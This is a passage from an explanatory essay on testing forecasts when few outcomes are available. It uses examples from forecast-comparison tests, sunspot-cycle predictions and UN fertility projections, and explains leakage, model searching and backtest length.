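The fundamentals forecasts have not clearly beaten a tie either. From 1992 to 2020, their average missed by 2.1 points per election, while predicting a tie would have missed by 2.3. Gelman gives 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996 as examples of elections that were clearly not coin flips, but only the last two fall in that period. He accepts that a coin flip has not been a bad forecast in most elections since 2000.

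Scoring vote shares makes it much easier to show that a forecast beats an uninformed guess, but not much easier to show that it beats a good rival. A forecaster can get the same gain with novels or earthquakes by scoring a quantity, such as a chapter count or a date, instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

### Testing a difference in average score

Economists usually compare two forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each prediction, the forecaster subtracts one model's score from the other's. If the *n* differences have average $\bar d$, the test statistic is

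$$DM=\sqrt{n}\;\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ estimates how much the differences vary, with an allowance for correlation between neighbouring ones. If the models are equally good and *n* is large, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 only 5 per cent of the time, so a value beyond that range counts as significant.

In the invented series 10, 12, 15, 15, 19, the straight line beat the baseline by 2.0 and 2.5 in two rounds and lost by 2.3 in the other. The average lead is 0.72, $\hat\sigma$ is 2.17, and the statistic is 0.58, which is far from significant. If the line's true advantage and the variation were as large as these three rounds suggest, then by the formula from the elections it would take about 37 rounds to reach a 95 per cent chance that the line was ahead.

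The threshold of 1.96 is wrong for so few rounds, because it treats $\hat\sigma$ as if it were known exactly. Suppose that the three differences are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The original test would then find a significant difference 25 per cent of the time, five times the intended rate. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold published a correction in 1997. For forecasts *h* steps ahead, it multiplies the statistic by

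$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and takes the threshold from Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. With three rounds of one-step forecasts, this lowers the line's statistic to 0.47 and raises the threshold to 4.30. To reach it, a model's average lead would have to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of its leads. For one-step forecasts the corrected test is simply the ordinary t-test on the differences, and its false-positive rate in the bell-curve case is exactly 5 per cent.

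Forecasts several steps ahead are harder to compare because they overlap. One surprise affects several forecasts in a row, so their score differences are correlated, and a short record gives a poor estimate of that correlation. Fixed-smoothing methods average over a larger share of the record when estimating $\hat\sigma$, then use wider thresholds because the estimate is still noisy.

Shin and Schor (2026) tested these remedies in *ForeComp*. They simulated pairs of forecasts that were equally accurate on average, 5,000 times in each setting, and counted how often each test wrongly found a difference. The figures below are averages over four settings. A perfect test would show 5 per cent in every setting.

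| Test | 25 forecasts, 1 step ahead | 25 forecasts, 12 steps ahead | 75 forecasts, 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 7% | 35% | 16% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Fixed-smoothing (Bartlett version) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The choice of test can also change the conclusion about real forecasts. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change baseline over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test gave a statistic of 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant. The fixed-smoothing version gave 2.26, which was not significant because its threshold is about 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result when the tests disagree like this.

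A test with the right false-positive rate can still miss a real difference. In simulations where one forecast really was better, the original test detected the difference only 9 per cent of the time with 75 one-step forecasts, and the fixed-smoothing test 13 per cent, after Shin and Schor had adjusted both to the same false-positive rate. With 1,000 forecasts, the figures were 75 and 81 per cent. Nobody designed these methods for three rounds. One fixed-smoothing method in the package estimates the variation from a set of cosine waves, and the default number of waves, which depends on the length of the record, is zero for three rounds.

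Comparisons with a naive baseline can also be unreliable. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, point out that a naive forecast can stay wrong in the same direction for a long time, which makes successive score differences strongly correlated. The test then loses the ability to detect a real advantage, and if the correlation is strong enough it finds differences that do not exist. A good forecast's advantage may therefore be less likely to be significant against a poor baseline than against a decent rival. Fixed-smoothing methods do not solve this when the correlation is very strong relative to the length of the record.

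One extreme instalment can also hide a real difference. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove that as a single score difference grows, the statistic tends towards 1 in size, because that difference raises both the average and the estimated variation. In their example, professional forecasts of US output growth are significantly better than a naive forecast, but not when the comparison includes the Covid-19 quarters. They recommend leaving such short periods out. With five instalments, that is hard to distinguish from what Bakun and Lindh did when they set aside the 1934 earthquake, so the forecaster would need a reason for leaving an instalment out that does not depend on the scores.

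### Only the misses count

When two models give prediction intervals, the number of useful observations can be smaller still. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, starts from the interval score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing. Let *w* be the width of an interval and *o* the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For two models A and B, Coelho's lemma states that

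$$\text{IS}_A-\text{IS}_B=(w_A-w_B)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(o_A-o_B)$$

where α is the probability that the intervals are supposed to leave out. When both intervals contain the outcome, *o* is zero for both, and the difference in score is just the difference in width. Anyone could have calculated that before the outcome was known. Only a miss by at least one model adds information, so Coelho treats the number of misses as the effective sample size.

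In a short backtest, this favours intervals that are too narrow. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, model B gives the correct 80 per cent intervals, and model A gives intervals half as wide. A's expected score is worse (4.44 against 3.51), but A still gets the better total in about 30 per cent of three-round backtests. With 95 per cent intervals, halving the width nearly doubles the expected score, yet A gets the better total about 40 per cent of the time.

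Coelho also proves a minimum for the number of misses. Let *H* be the distance between the ends of the two models' intervals, Δ the true difference in their average scores, and δ the largest acceptable probability of a wrong conclusion in either direction. For some pairs of forecasts, any test whatever needs an expected number of misses of at least

$$\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)\left(\frac{H}{\Delta}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

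In a comparison of six forecasting methods on seven real datasets, the median ratio of Δ to *H* was 0.35 for 80 per cent intervals. With that ratio and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 12 misses. In the pair of forecasts that Coelho uses for the proof, the narrower 80 per cent interval misses about one outcome in ten, so 12 misses take roughly 120 predictions. For 99 per cent intervals with the same ratio, the minimum is 13 misses, which take about 2,600 predictions. A calibrated model making three predictions with 80 per cent intervals will miss 0.6 times on average.

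The Diebold–Mariano test is not bound by this limit. When there are no misses, the score differences all favour the narrower intervals and vary only as much as the widths do. The estimated variation is therefore small, which makes the statistic large. Coelho shows that if the narrower interval misses with probability *p*, the chance of a significant result in its favour over *n* rounds is at least about $(1-p)^n$, whichever model is better. The approximation is close when *n* is large, and exact if the widths never change.

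Simulations show the same bias when there are a few misses. Coelho compared pairs of 99 per cent intervals that had equal expected scores, over 250 rounds. The test was designed to wrongly favour the narrower interval 2.5 per cent of the time, but it did so 12.0 per cent of the time when outcomes followed a bell curve and 18.6 per cent when extreme outcomes were more common. The error rate was more than twice the intended rate in every case where the narrower interval was expected to miss fewer than 25 times.

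The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction and a fixed-smoothing method changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both correct the estimate of variation, but the problem here is lopsided differences, with many small gains for the narrower interval and a few large losses. The bootstrap-t, a version of the test that sets its thresholds by repeatedly resampling the observed rounds, largely removed the bias. It is of little use with three rounds, which allow only ten different resamples.

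Coelho found the same tilt in forecasts of losses on seven stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225. Six standard models each forecast a loss that the market should exceed on 2.5 per cent of days, and the average loss on those days. Banks' capital requirements depend on such forecasts, which are usually tested over 250 days. In a typical test period, the loss exceeded at least one of the two forecasts being compared on only nine days. When the Diebold–Mariano test found a significant difference, it favoured the less cautious model 73 per cent of the time. Of the results favouring the less cautious model, 18.4 per cent contradicted the ranking of the two models on all the other days, compared with 6.9 per cent of those favouring the more cautious model. The gap between those two rates is uncertain because the periods overlap and the models share the same returns. Its 95 per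 cent interval is 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points.

Coelho advises forecasters to report the number of rounds in which the difference in scores was not equal to the difference in interval widths. In the test on book 3, the crude intervals of plus or minus six chapters contained all nine outcomes. If Vale's 80 per cent intervals also contained all nine, that number is zero, and the comparison depends only on which set of intervals was narrower.

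## Why can a model match the past and miss the next instalment?

In March 2006 the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) announced a "breakthrough forecast" of the next sunspot cycle. Sunspots are dark, strongly magnetic patches on the Sun, and their number rises and falls about every 11 years. Astronomers number the cycles from the 1750s, and cycle 24 was about to begin. In *Predicting the strength of solar cycle 24 using a flux-transport dynamo-based tool*, Dikpati, de Toma and Gilman (2006) predicted that its peak would be 30 to 50 per cent higher than that of cycle 23. NCAR justified its confidence in a press release, *Unprecedented forecast issued for next sunspot cycle* (2006), by reporting that in test runs the model had simulated the strength of the past eight cycles with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

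Cycle 24 was the weakest in a century. On the scale astronomers now use, cycle 23 peaked at a sunspot number of about 180, so the forecast implied a peak between 234 and 270 for cycle 24, which actually peaked at 113.

### What the eight cycles had tested

The NCAR model simulates the solar dynamo, the process by which moving, electrically charged gas generates the Sun's magnetic field. Old sunspots leave magnetic remnants on the surface. A slow current carries these to the poles, down into the interior and back towards the equator, where the Sun's rotation stretches them into the fields that produce new sunspots. *Simulating and predicting solar cycles using a flux-transport dynamo* (Dikpati and Gilman, 2006) fed the model observed sunspot areas from cycle 12 onwards. It used the first four cycles to fill the simulated current with magnetic remnants, then compared the model's output with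 the peaks of cycles 16 to 23.

This was more than a curve fit, because the model had no separate setting for each cycle and built each peak from the remnants of the three cycles before it. But it was not a backtest, because the team knew all eight peaks when they built the model and used the whole record to make some of their choices. Dikpati (2008), in *Predicting cycle 24 using various dynamo-based tools*, explains that they set the speed of the current to give a cycle of 10.75 years, the average since cycle 12. They then stretched or compressed every observed cycle to that length, because otherwise the model drifted out of step with the Sun. A forecaster working before cycle 16 could not have known that average, or when the cycle then in progress would end.

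The figure of 98 per cent probably comes from the correlation between the simulated and observed peaks, which Dikpati gives as 0.987. A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. It would be the same if every simulated peak were twice as high, so 0.987 does not mean that the model was 98.7 per cent accurate. The model also could not predict how long a cycle would last, because the team had made every cycle the same length, yet Scientific American reported that it had been more than 98 per cent effective in predicting both the strength and the duration of the eight cycles.

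Only the forecast for cycle 24 predicted something unknown. Its range was 30 to 50 per cent. The higher figure came from assuming that the current kept a constant speed, and the lower one came from allowing for changes that astronomers had observed since 1996, so the range was not a prediction interval.

Two groups had already forecast a weak cycle 24 from the magnetic field at the Sun's poles. In a 2006 letter to Nature, Steven Tobias, David Hughes and Nigel Weiss objected to models like Dikpati's. By Dikpati's account, they argued that such models have no predictive power because they replace poorly known physics with adjustable quantities, and that chaos in the dynamo makes forecasting even harder. Dikpati replied that only results can show a model's skill, and that one can forecast a river's average flow without forecasting its eddies. It is fair to judge a model by its results, but in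 2006 the only results were for eight peaks that the team already knew.

### How the next cycle leaked into the test

In 2007, Cameron and Schüssler gave a more specific warning in *Solar cycle prediction using precursors and flux transport models*. They built a much simpler model of the Sun's surface and used the amount of magnetic flux crossing the equator to predict the next cycle. When they prepared the sunspot data as the NCAR team had, with all the spots in a narrow band that moved steadily towards the equator, the predictor had a correlation of 0.90 with the next peak. When they put every sunspot group at its recorded latitude, the correlation fell to 0.33, although more realistic data should have improved it.

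The reason was leakage. The simplified band moved from one sunspot minimum to the next, so it depended on the dates of the minima, and each date contains information about the cycle that follows:

1. Neighbouring cycles overlap, so the first spots of the new cycle appear while the old one is still fading.
2. Strong cycles rise faster than weak ones.
3. A strong new cycle therefore overtakes the old one sooner, which makes the minimum earlier (by about a year in their example).
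4. Three years before an early minimum, the old cycle has had less time to fade. In the example, activity at that point is about twice as high as it is before a late minimum.
5. High activity three years before the minimum therefore goes with a strong next cycle, but nobody can identify that moment until the minimum has passed.

Cameron and Schüssler confirmed this with artificial cycles of random strength, each independent of the one before. In 1,000 series of eight cycles, activity three years before the minimum still had a median correlation of 0.83 with the following peak. The correlation exceeded 0.95 in 5 per cent of the series.

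Leakage of this kind can make a model with no predictive skill do well in a test, although by itself it would rarely produce a correlation as high as 0.987. Cameron and Schüssler only conjectured that it affected the NCAR model, and suggested checking by using the real latitudes. Dikpati accepted that the model needed daily latitude data but left this for later. Meanwhile the team tried sunspot areas averaged over a shorter time and found that the correlation with the long-term averages did not change, but this does not test the conjecture.

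The same problem affected the cycle 24 forecast that Cameron and Schüssler made with their own model. They had to guess when the coming minimum would be. A minimum at the start of 2007 gave a peak of about 160 on the scale then in use, one in mid-2007 gave 130, and one at the start of 2008 gave 110. The minimum came in December 2008. The method seemed to work so well on past cycles because the forecaster can look up the date of the minimum. Vale's smoothing of books 4 and 5 was a more direct leak.

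### When the data themselves change

Revised data can also leak later knowledge into a test. Astronomers replaced the official sunspot series in July 2015, and *Solar cycle prediction* (Petrovay, 2019) lists the main changes. They dropped an old scaling factor of 0.6, which raised every value by two-thirds. They removed an inflation of 15 to 20 per cent that probably began in 1947, when the Zurich observatory changed how it weighted spots. They also raised the values for 1849 to 1864 by 14 per cent and corrected a drift after 1981.

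Testing a method on cycle 19, which peaked in 1958, with the new series means using corrections made 57 years later. Multiplying by a single factor doesn't undo them, because they changed the cycles' relative heights. The proper remedy is to fit the model to the figures as they stood at each forecast origin. Economists keep archives of old data releases for this purpose.

The revision also makes it harder to tell how accurate past forecasts were. In *Solar Cycle Prediction*, Karak (2026) reviews about 100 forecasts of cycle 24 and more than 130 of cycle 25. Karak concludes that forecasters expected a strong cycle 24, yet gives their average forecast as 106, slightly below the actual peak of 113.

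The average forecast of 106 is almost certainly on the old scale, while the actual peak of 113 is on the new one. Karak converts old forecasts by multiplying them by 1.43, which turns the average into 151 and the standard deviation from 30 into 43. *Progress in Solar Cycle Predictions* (Nandy, 2020) converted a similar set of forecasts and found the same standard deviation, with an average of 165. On the old scale, the actual peak was about 79. The average forecast was at least a third too high on either scale, so the review's conclusion is right even though the printed average seems to contradict it.

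| | Cycle 24 | Cycle 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual peak | 113 | 161 |
| Average forecast | 151 (Karak, converted) or 165 (Nandy) | 132 (Karak) |
| Standard deviation of forecasts | 43 | 39 |
| Peak of the previous cycle | 180 | 113 |

### Which sunspot forecasts did better

Forecasters overestimated cycle 24 and underestimated cycle 25. Both times the average forecast lay between the previous cycle's peak and the actual one, so it was more accurate than repeating the previous peak. But that baseline is easy to beat, and for cycle 25, predicting 185, which Nandy gives as the average peak of the previous ten cycles, would have done about as well as the average forecaster.

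Karak finds that the most successful method for cycle 24 was to measure the magnetic field at the Sun's poles around solar minimum. The method has a good physical basis, because the next cycle grows from the polar field. Many more groups used it for cycle 25, but their forecasts averaged 122, further from the actual 161 than the average of all methods. Karak suggests that some of them measured the field before it had finished growing, and that measurements of the poles are poor because we see them at a steep angle. Machine-learning forecasts averaged 133, almost the same as the rest.

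One dynamo model correctly predicted a weak cycle 24 from the polar field, contradicting the NCAR model. According to Karak, the same method performed poorly on cycle 25. Its success on cycle 24 was therefore weak evidence of how it would do on cycle 25, even though it had made a real forecast.

Agreement between models was not much of a guide either. Nandy argued in 2020 that physics-based forecasts had converged on a weak cycle 25, and took this as a sign of progress. The four central forecasts (89, 110, 118 and 125) were all too low, as were the upper ends of the three ranges given with them. The models used similar physics and observations, so their errors were probably related.

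Cycle 25 began in December 2019 and peaked in October 2024. Karak finds that forecasts moved close to the right value only after 2022, when the cycle was clearly growing. Almost all those made from 2015 to 2021 were too low. Forecasts of cycle 24 made in 2009, however, were no better than earlier ones. Karak considers a rough forecast possible two or three years before the minimum, when the new polar field is growing, but regards any forecast made before the previous cycle's maximum as meaningless. Anyone reporting a backtest should therefore state how far ahead each forecast was made, because predicting a cycle two years after it has begun is easier than what was attempted with the NCAR model.

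### Choosing the model after seeing the outcomes

A forecaster can make a model fit better by adjusting it after comparing it with the outcomes. Cameron and Schüssler show how much this can improve the fit. The table gives the correlation between their predictor and the next cycle's peak under different treatments of the sunspots' latitudes.

| Treatment of latitudes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Narrow moving band, as in the NCAR model | 0.90 |
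| The same, with two settings tuned | 0.95 |
| Smooth curves through monthly average latitudes | 0.75 |
| Smooth curves through individual sunspot groups | 0.45 |
| Monthly average latitudes, without smoothing | 0.43 |
| Each group at its own latitude | 0.33 |

A researcher could defend most of these treatments on physical grounds. If they tried all of them and published only the second, they would report a correlation of 0.95, and readers could not know about the 0.33. Cameron and Schüssler called the tuning "dubious for obvious reasons" and did not pursue it.

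When outcomes are few, a model with several adjustable settings can fit them closely by chance. If a forecaster fits *n* outcomes by ordinary regression on *k* quantities that are pure noise, the regression will on average appear to explain a share *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variance. With eight outcomes, three such quantities appear to explain 43 per cent and six appear to explain 86 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93. A dynamo model is not a regression, and physics limits its settings, but Petrovay warns that a model with many parameters can fit many observations without being right, and that faster computers have made such fine-tuning possible.

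The adjustment need not be deliberate. Researchers look for mistakes when a result is poor, and often find them, but they check good results less carefully. Even a researcher who fits just one model to a sunspot record has usually read about what worked on it before.

### Luck among many models

Searching over models can mislead even if nobody adjusts anything. Suppose that a model predicts by coin flip whether each instalment will be higher or lower than the last. It has no skill, but it will call three test instalments correctly with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8. If a forecaster tries ten such models independently, the probability that at least one gets all three right is

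$$1-\left(\frac78\right)^{10}\approx 0.74$$

A forecaster who reports only that model has a perfect record, but the model still has an even chance of being wrong about the next instalment. The table shows how the chance of a perfect record by luck rises with the number of models, and how long the test must be to keep that chance below 5 per cent.

| Models tried | Chance that at least one gets three out of three | Test instalments needed |
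|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 5 |
| 10 | 74% | 8 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 11 |

Real models are rarely independent. Ten models that always make the same predictions count as one, so their chance of a perfect record is 1 in 8. For ten partly similar models, the chance would normally be between that and the 74 per cent for independent models. But the count should include models the forecaster discarded, and arguably those that other people tried on the same data.

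Sunspot forecasting is a search of this kind, carried out by a whole field. If a computer drew 100 forecasts of cycle 24 from a bell curve with Nandy's average of 165 and standard deviation of 43, about nine would fall within ten points of the actual peak. Those nine would look like successful methods, though none had any skill. Cameron and Schüssler suggested that a method based on magnetic disturbances at the Earth might be just one of many possible methods that happened to fit. It had a correlation of 0.97 over cycles 12 to 22 and then overestimated cycle 23 by more than 30 per cent.

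The search can also take place within one paper. Nandy lists a 2019 study by Dani and Sulistiani that applied four machine-learning methods to cycle 25 and obtained peaks of 159, 110, 96 and 94. The first was almost exactly right. Because the study published all four, readers can see that one success in four forecasts that ranged so widely is not very surprising. Had it published only the first, it would look like a triumph. (That method also put the peak in September 2023, 13 months too early.)

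### How long a backtest must be

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu worked out a minimum length for backtests of investment strategies, which a computer can generate and test by the thousand. They measure success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return in excess of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess. Most investors consider an annual ratio of 1 good.

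Suppose that a researcher tests *N* independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. Over *y* years, luck alone gives each an estimated annual ratio that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. The best of them will on average show a ratio of $E_N/\sqrt{y}$, where $E_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. Setting this equal to a target ratio SR and solving for *y* gives the minimum backtest length in years:

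$$\text{MinBTL}\approx\left(\frac{E_N}{\text{SR}}\right)^2<\frac{2\ln N}{\text{SR}^2}$$

$$E_N\approx(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve, *e* is 2.718 and γ is 0.577. For a target Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum backtest length is 2.5 years for ten strategies, 5 years for 45, and 6.4 years for 100. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 even if all are worthless. A backtest longer than the minimum is not necessarily safe, because at the minimum length the best worthless strategy still reaches the target on average.

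The same reasoning applies to instalments if the forecaster replaces the Sharpe ratio with a model's average lead over the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of its leads. Over three rounds, the best of ten worthless models would have a ratio of about 0.9. In the invented series 10, 12, 15, 15, 19, the straight line had a ratio of only 0.33. If it had been the best of ten models, luck alone would be expected to produce a ratio at least that high in any backtest shorter than about 20 rounds. These figures are rough because three rounds give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

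The minimum amount of past data needed grows slowly with the number of models tried, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Someone with 50 years of share prices can therefore test a good many strategies, but for someone with only five novels, even a second or third model raises the minimum considerably relative to the data available.

### Does holding data back solve the problem?

In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005), Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian disputed the natural view that the remedy is to test the model on data not used to fit it. Economists had often found that one variable seemed to predict another in the full sample but not in held-out data. Many concluded that the full-sample result came from searching through the data and that the held-out result should be trusted instead.

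Inoue and Kilian begin their reply by pointing out that a researcher can search over held-out results as easily as over full-sample ones. If someone fits a model to the early data, tests it on the later data, dislikes the result and tries another model, they are using the later data to choose. All ten coin-flipping models above were tested on held-out data, and one still looked perfect.

A researcher can correct either kind of test by setting a higher threshold that allows for the number of models. With ten independent models, each must pass a test that a worthless model would pass only 0.5 per cent of the time, if the chance of any false success is to stay at 5 per cent. After this correction, neither kind of test is more prone to false discoveries than the other. (Three right-or-wrong calls cannot meet the higher threshold at all, since a coin-flipper gets them all right 12.5 per cent of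 the time.)

The remaining difference is in power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A held-out test has less power because it uses only part of the data. Suppose each instalment provides one noisy measurement of an effect, the effect is 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the forecaster knows this standard deviation. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will detect the effect 56 per cent of the time with five instalments and 40 per cent with three. Inoue and Kilian argue that this explains the economists' pattern better than searching does. In their view, many of the relationships were real, and the held-out tests were too weak to find them. They conclude that full-sample tests will usually be more credible.

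The argument is correct about searching, but there is still a good case for held-out tests. To make the correction, researchers must know how many models they tried and how flexible each one was. This is manageable for a regression with two variables, but nobody could calculate it for the NCAR model, whose settings came from years of work by several groups. A held-out test penalises flexibility without anyone having to measure it, because the model is scored only on the next instalment, however well it fits the earlier ones.

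Held-out tests also resemble forecasting more closely than full-sample tests do. A full-sample test measures whether a relationship held on average over the whole record, whereas a test on the latest instalments can show that it has recently stopped holding. If the forecaster chooses one model beforehand and uses the held-out data only once, the result needs no correction for searching among models.

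When a sequence is short and famous, it is hard to keep the test outcomes from influencing the model's design. Everyone who studies sunspots knows that cycle 19 was enormous and cycle 24 weak, so the designer knows about them even if the computer is not given those values. Only outcomes that nobody yet knows avoid this problem completely, which is the main argument for registering forecasts in advance.

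With only a handful of instalments, it is sensible for forecasters to run the held-out test and report how many models they tested this way. If the model is simple enough for a full-sample test, that result is worth reporting too, because the held-out test will often miss a real effect. If the two tests disagree, forecasters can't assume the held-out result is right.

### Leaving out what does not fit

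Dropping an inconvenient observation is another way of choosing a model after the fact, and it matters more when there are few observations. In the invented series, the fourth value (15) lies furthest from the straight line. Leaving it out moves the prediction for the sixth from 20.5 to 21.4 and roughly halves the width of the 80 per cent interval, from 18.2–22.8 to 20.3–22.5, though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Bakun and Lindh's omission of the 1934 earthquake narrowed their window in the same way.

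Leaving out instalments is sometimes justified. Dikpati quotes the correlation of 0.987 for cycles 16 to 23 only, and attributes the worse agreement in the first few cycles to the conveyor belt still filling with magnetic remnants, which takes several cycles in that model. This reason follows from how the model works, so the team could have decided to exclude those cycles before seeing any results. A reason deserves much less trust if it applies to just one instalment and nobody mentioned it until that instalment failed to fit.

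The simplest safeguard is to report the forecast with and without the missing observation. The prediction interval should also allow for future exceptions. If one instalment in six has been an exception, the next may be one too.

### When the process changes

Even a backtest free of leakage and searching can mislead, because the process behind the sequence may change after the last test, and no test on instalments from before the change can reveal it. Suppose a model's 80 per cent intervals are perfectly calibrated for outcomes that follow a bell curve. If the average then shifts by one standard deviation, the intervals will contain only 60 per cent of outcomes. After a shift of two standard deviations, they will contain only 24 per cent.

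The change may be in how people measure or package the outcome. In 1947 an observatory changed how it weighted sunspots, which raised the official numbers without affecting the Sun's activity. Similarly, when Martin divided a book in two, Jon Snow's chapters went into the second volume, but he was still part of the story.

With a short record, it is often hard to tell whether the process has changed or is showing ordinary variation that the record had not yet captured. Researchers later traced the weakness of cycle 24 to the weak polar field that cycle 23 left behind. Petrovay reports that a group led by Jie Jiang reproduced this field in 2015, but only after putting individual sunspot regions into their model with their observed tilts. They found that the main cause was a few large "rogue" regions near the equator with abnormal magnetic orientations. Such regions are part of how the Sun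 normally works, but a handful can weaken the next cycle considerably.

The NCAR model estimated magnetic remnants from sunspot area, without data on the sunspots' orientation, so it could not account for these regions working against the polar field. It also relied on remnants from three previous cycles, whereas Karak finds no significant correlation between the polar field and any cycle after the next one. Karak's evidence covers only about ten cycles, most of them measured indirectly, but if the finding is right, the model matched eight past peaks with the wrong account of how one cycle affects another. This physical explanation would explain why the forecast failed, and it is compatible with Cameron and Schüssler's conjecture that leakage made the earlier match look so good.

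Forecasters who suspect a change can fit their model to recent instalments only, but in a short sequence this leaves very little data. Karak describes a dynamo model that was tuned to cycles 23 and 24, and suggests this may be why its forecast for cycle 25 was so low. The model predicted a peak of 89, the lowest of the four physics-based forecasts in Nandy's list, while the actual peak was 161.

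## What other evidence can be used when instalments are few?

Demographers also have to forecast short sequences. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the birth rates of a given period, and the United Nations (UN) has traditionally estimated it in five-year steps. *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (Alkema, Raftery and colleagues, 2011) had at most 11 five-year changes from which to estimate how fast fertility falls in any one country, but it had data for 196 countries.

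### Pooling many short sequences

Their model for a country whose families are getting smaller is

$$f_{c,t+1}=f_{c,t}-g(\theta_c,f_{c,t})+\varepsilon_{c,t}$$

where $f_{c,t}$ is fertility in country *c* and period *t*, *g* is the expected fall and ε is random variation. The expected fall is small at first, largest in the middle of the decline and small again near the end. Five parameters, written together as θ, set its speed and timing in each country.

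Estimates of five parameters from so few changes are unstable, so the model is hierarchical, like Vale's, with countries in place of characters. Each country's estimate is in effect a weighted average of its own record and the worldwide pattern. At its fastest, fertility fell by about 1 child every five years in Thailand and by about 0.4 in India. Mozambique's decline had barely begun, so the model gave a wide 95 per cent interval for its fastest fall, from about 0.3 to 0.8 children. The UN Population Division first used this kind of model in its 2010 projections (UN Population Division, 2020).

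Pooling also produces many more backtest scores. Alkema and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 1980 and predicted the next six periods, then fitted it to data up to 1995 and predicted the next three. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014) describe a similar test in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*. They used data from 1950 to 1990 to predict total population, fertility and life expectancy in 159 countries up to 2010, and they call the intervals reasonably well calibrated.

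*Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018) predicted fertility in 201 countries for two periods after 2005, which gave 402 outcomes. *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations* (Fosdick and Raftery, 2012) tested forecasts for 22 regions over four periods after 1990. The table shows coverage in the three fertility tests, averaged over all the periods each test predicted.

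| Test | 80% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries from 1980 (Alkema and colleagues) | 76% | – | 91% |
| Countries from 1995 (Alkema and colleagues) | 79% | – | 93% |
| Countries from 2005, standard method (Liu and Raftery) | 74.0% | – | 86.7% |
| Countries from 2005, revised method (Liu and Raftery) | 79.6% | – | 94.5% |
| Regions from 1990, independent errors (Fosdick and Raftery) | 68% | 78% | 89% |
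| Regions from 1990, correlated errors (Fosdick and Raftery) | 75% | 84% | 94% |

The standard method's intervals for countries are slightly too narrow. One reason is that it treats the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact, even though most countries lack long-standing, reliable birth registers. Liu and Raftery's revised method allows for errors in the surveys and censuses behind those estimates, which brings coverage close to the stated levels.

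They also limited their data more strictly to what a forecaster could have known. They took past fertility from the UN's 2008 revision, although better estimates existed by the time they wrote, and they dropped any survey series that ran past 2005. Alkema and colleagues used the 2008 revision even for forecasts from 1980, so their test included almost three decades of later corrections. This may partly explain why the standard method did better in their tests, though the tests also cover different years.

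### What pooling assumes

Pooling assumes that the forecaster has no prior reason to expect any particular sequence to differ from the rest in a known direction. The population test left out 38 countries with widespread HIV epidemics because their death rates followed a very different pattern. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) presents a separate model for such countries. When the model was fitted to data up to 2010, its 80 per cent intervals for total population in 2010–2015 contained the outcome in all but one of 40 countries, so they were probably too wide.

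The assumption is harder to check when only a few of the sequences have reached the stage that matters. The UN's model expects fertility to recover after a long decline. Raftery and colleagues estimated the speed of recovery from the 21 countries where it had begun, 19 of them European. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) examined what happened later in 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. In 40 of them, fertility rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest level, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5.

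Ciganda and colleagues also ran a new backtest of the UN model on 144 populations, with forecasts of up to 15 years from 1995, 2000 and 2006. Overall coverage was close to the stated levels. But among populations that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, 19.6 per cent of outcomes fell below the 80 per cent intervals, nearly twice the expected 10 per cent. A forecaster could not have found this fault with data from only one country, and even with 144 populations would have to score the groups separately to find it.

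A model with good coverage for one quantity may have poor coverage for another. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* compares two models whose intervals for life expectancy were too wide. One of them, the widely used Lee–Carter model, still seriously understated the uncertainty about death rates at the oldest ages.

### When one shock affects every sequence

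A recession or a new contraceptive can change fertility in many countries at once, so forecast errors in different countries can be correlated. For countries with fewer than five children per woman, Fosdick and Raftery estimated a correlation of 0.11 between two countries with no geographical or colonial link, and 0.46 between neighbours in the same region. Correlation makes little difference to the forecast for a single country, but it makes a regional average much less certain because shared errors do not cancel out as independent errors largely would. In Eastern Africa, allowing for correlation eventually triples the variance of the regional forecast.

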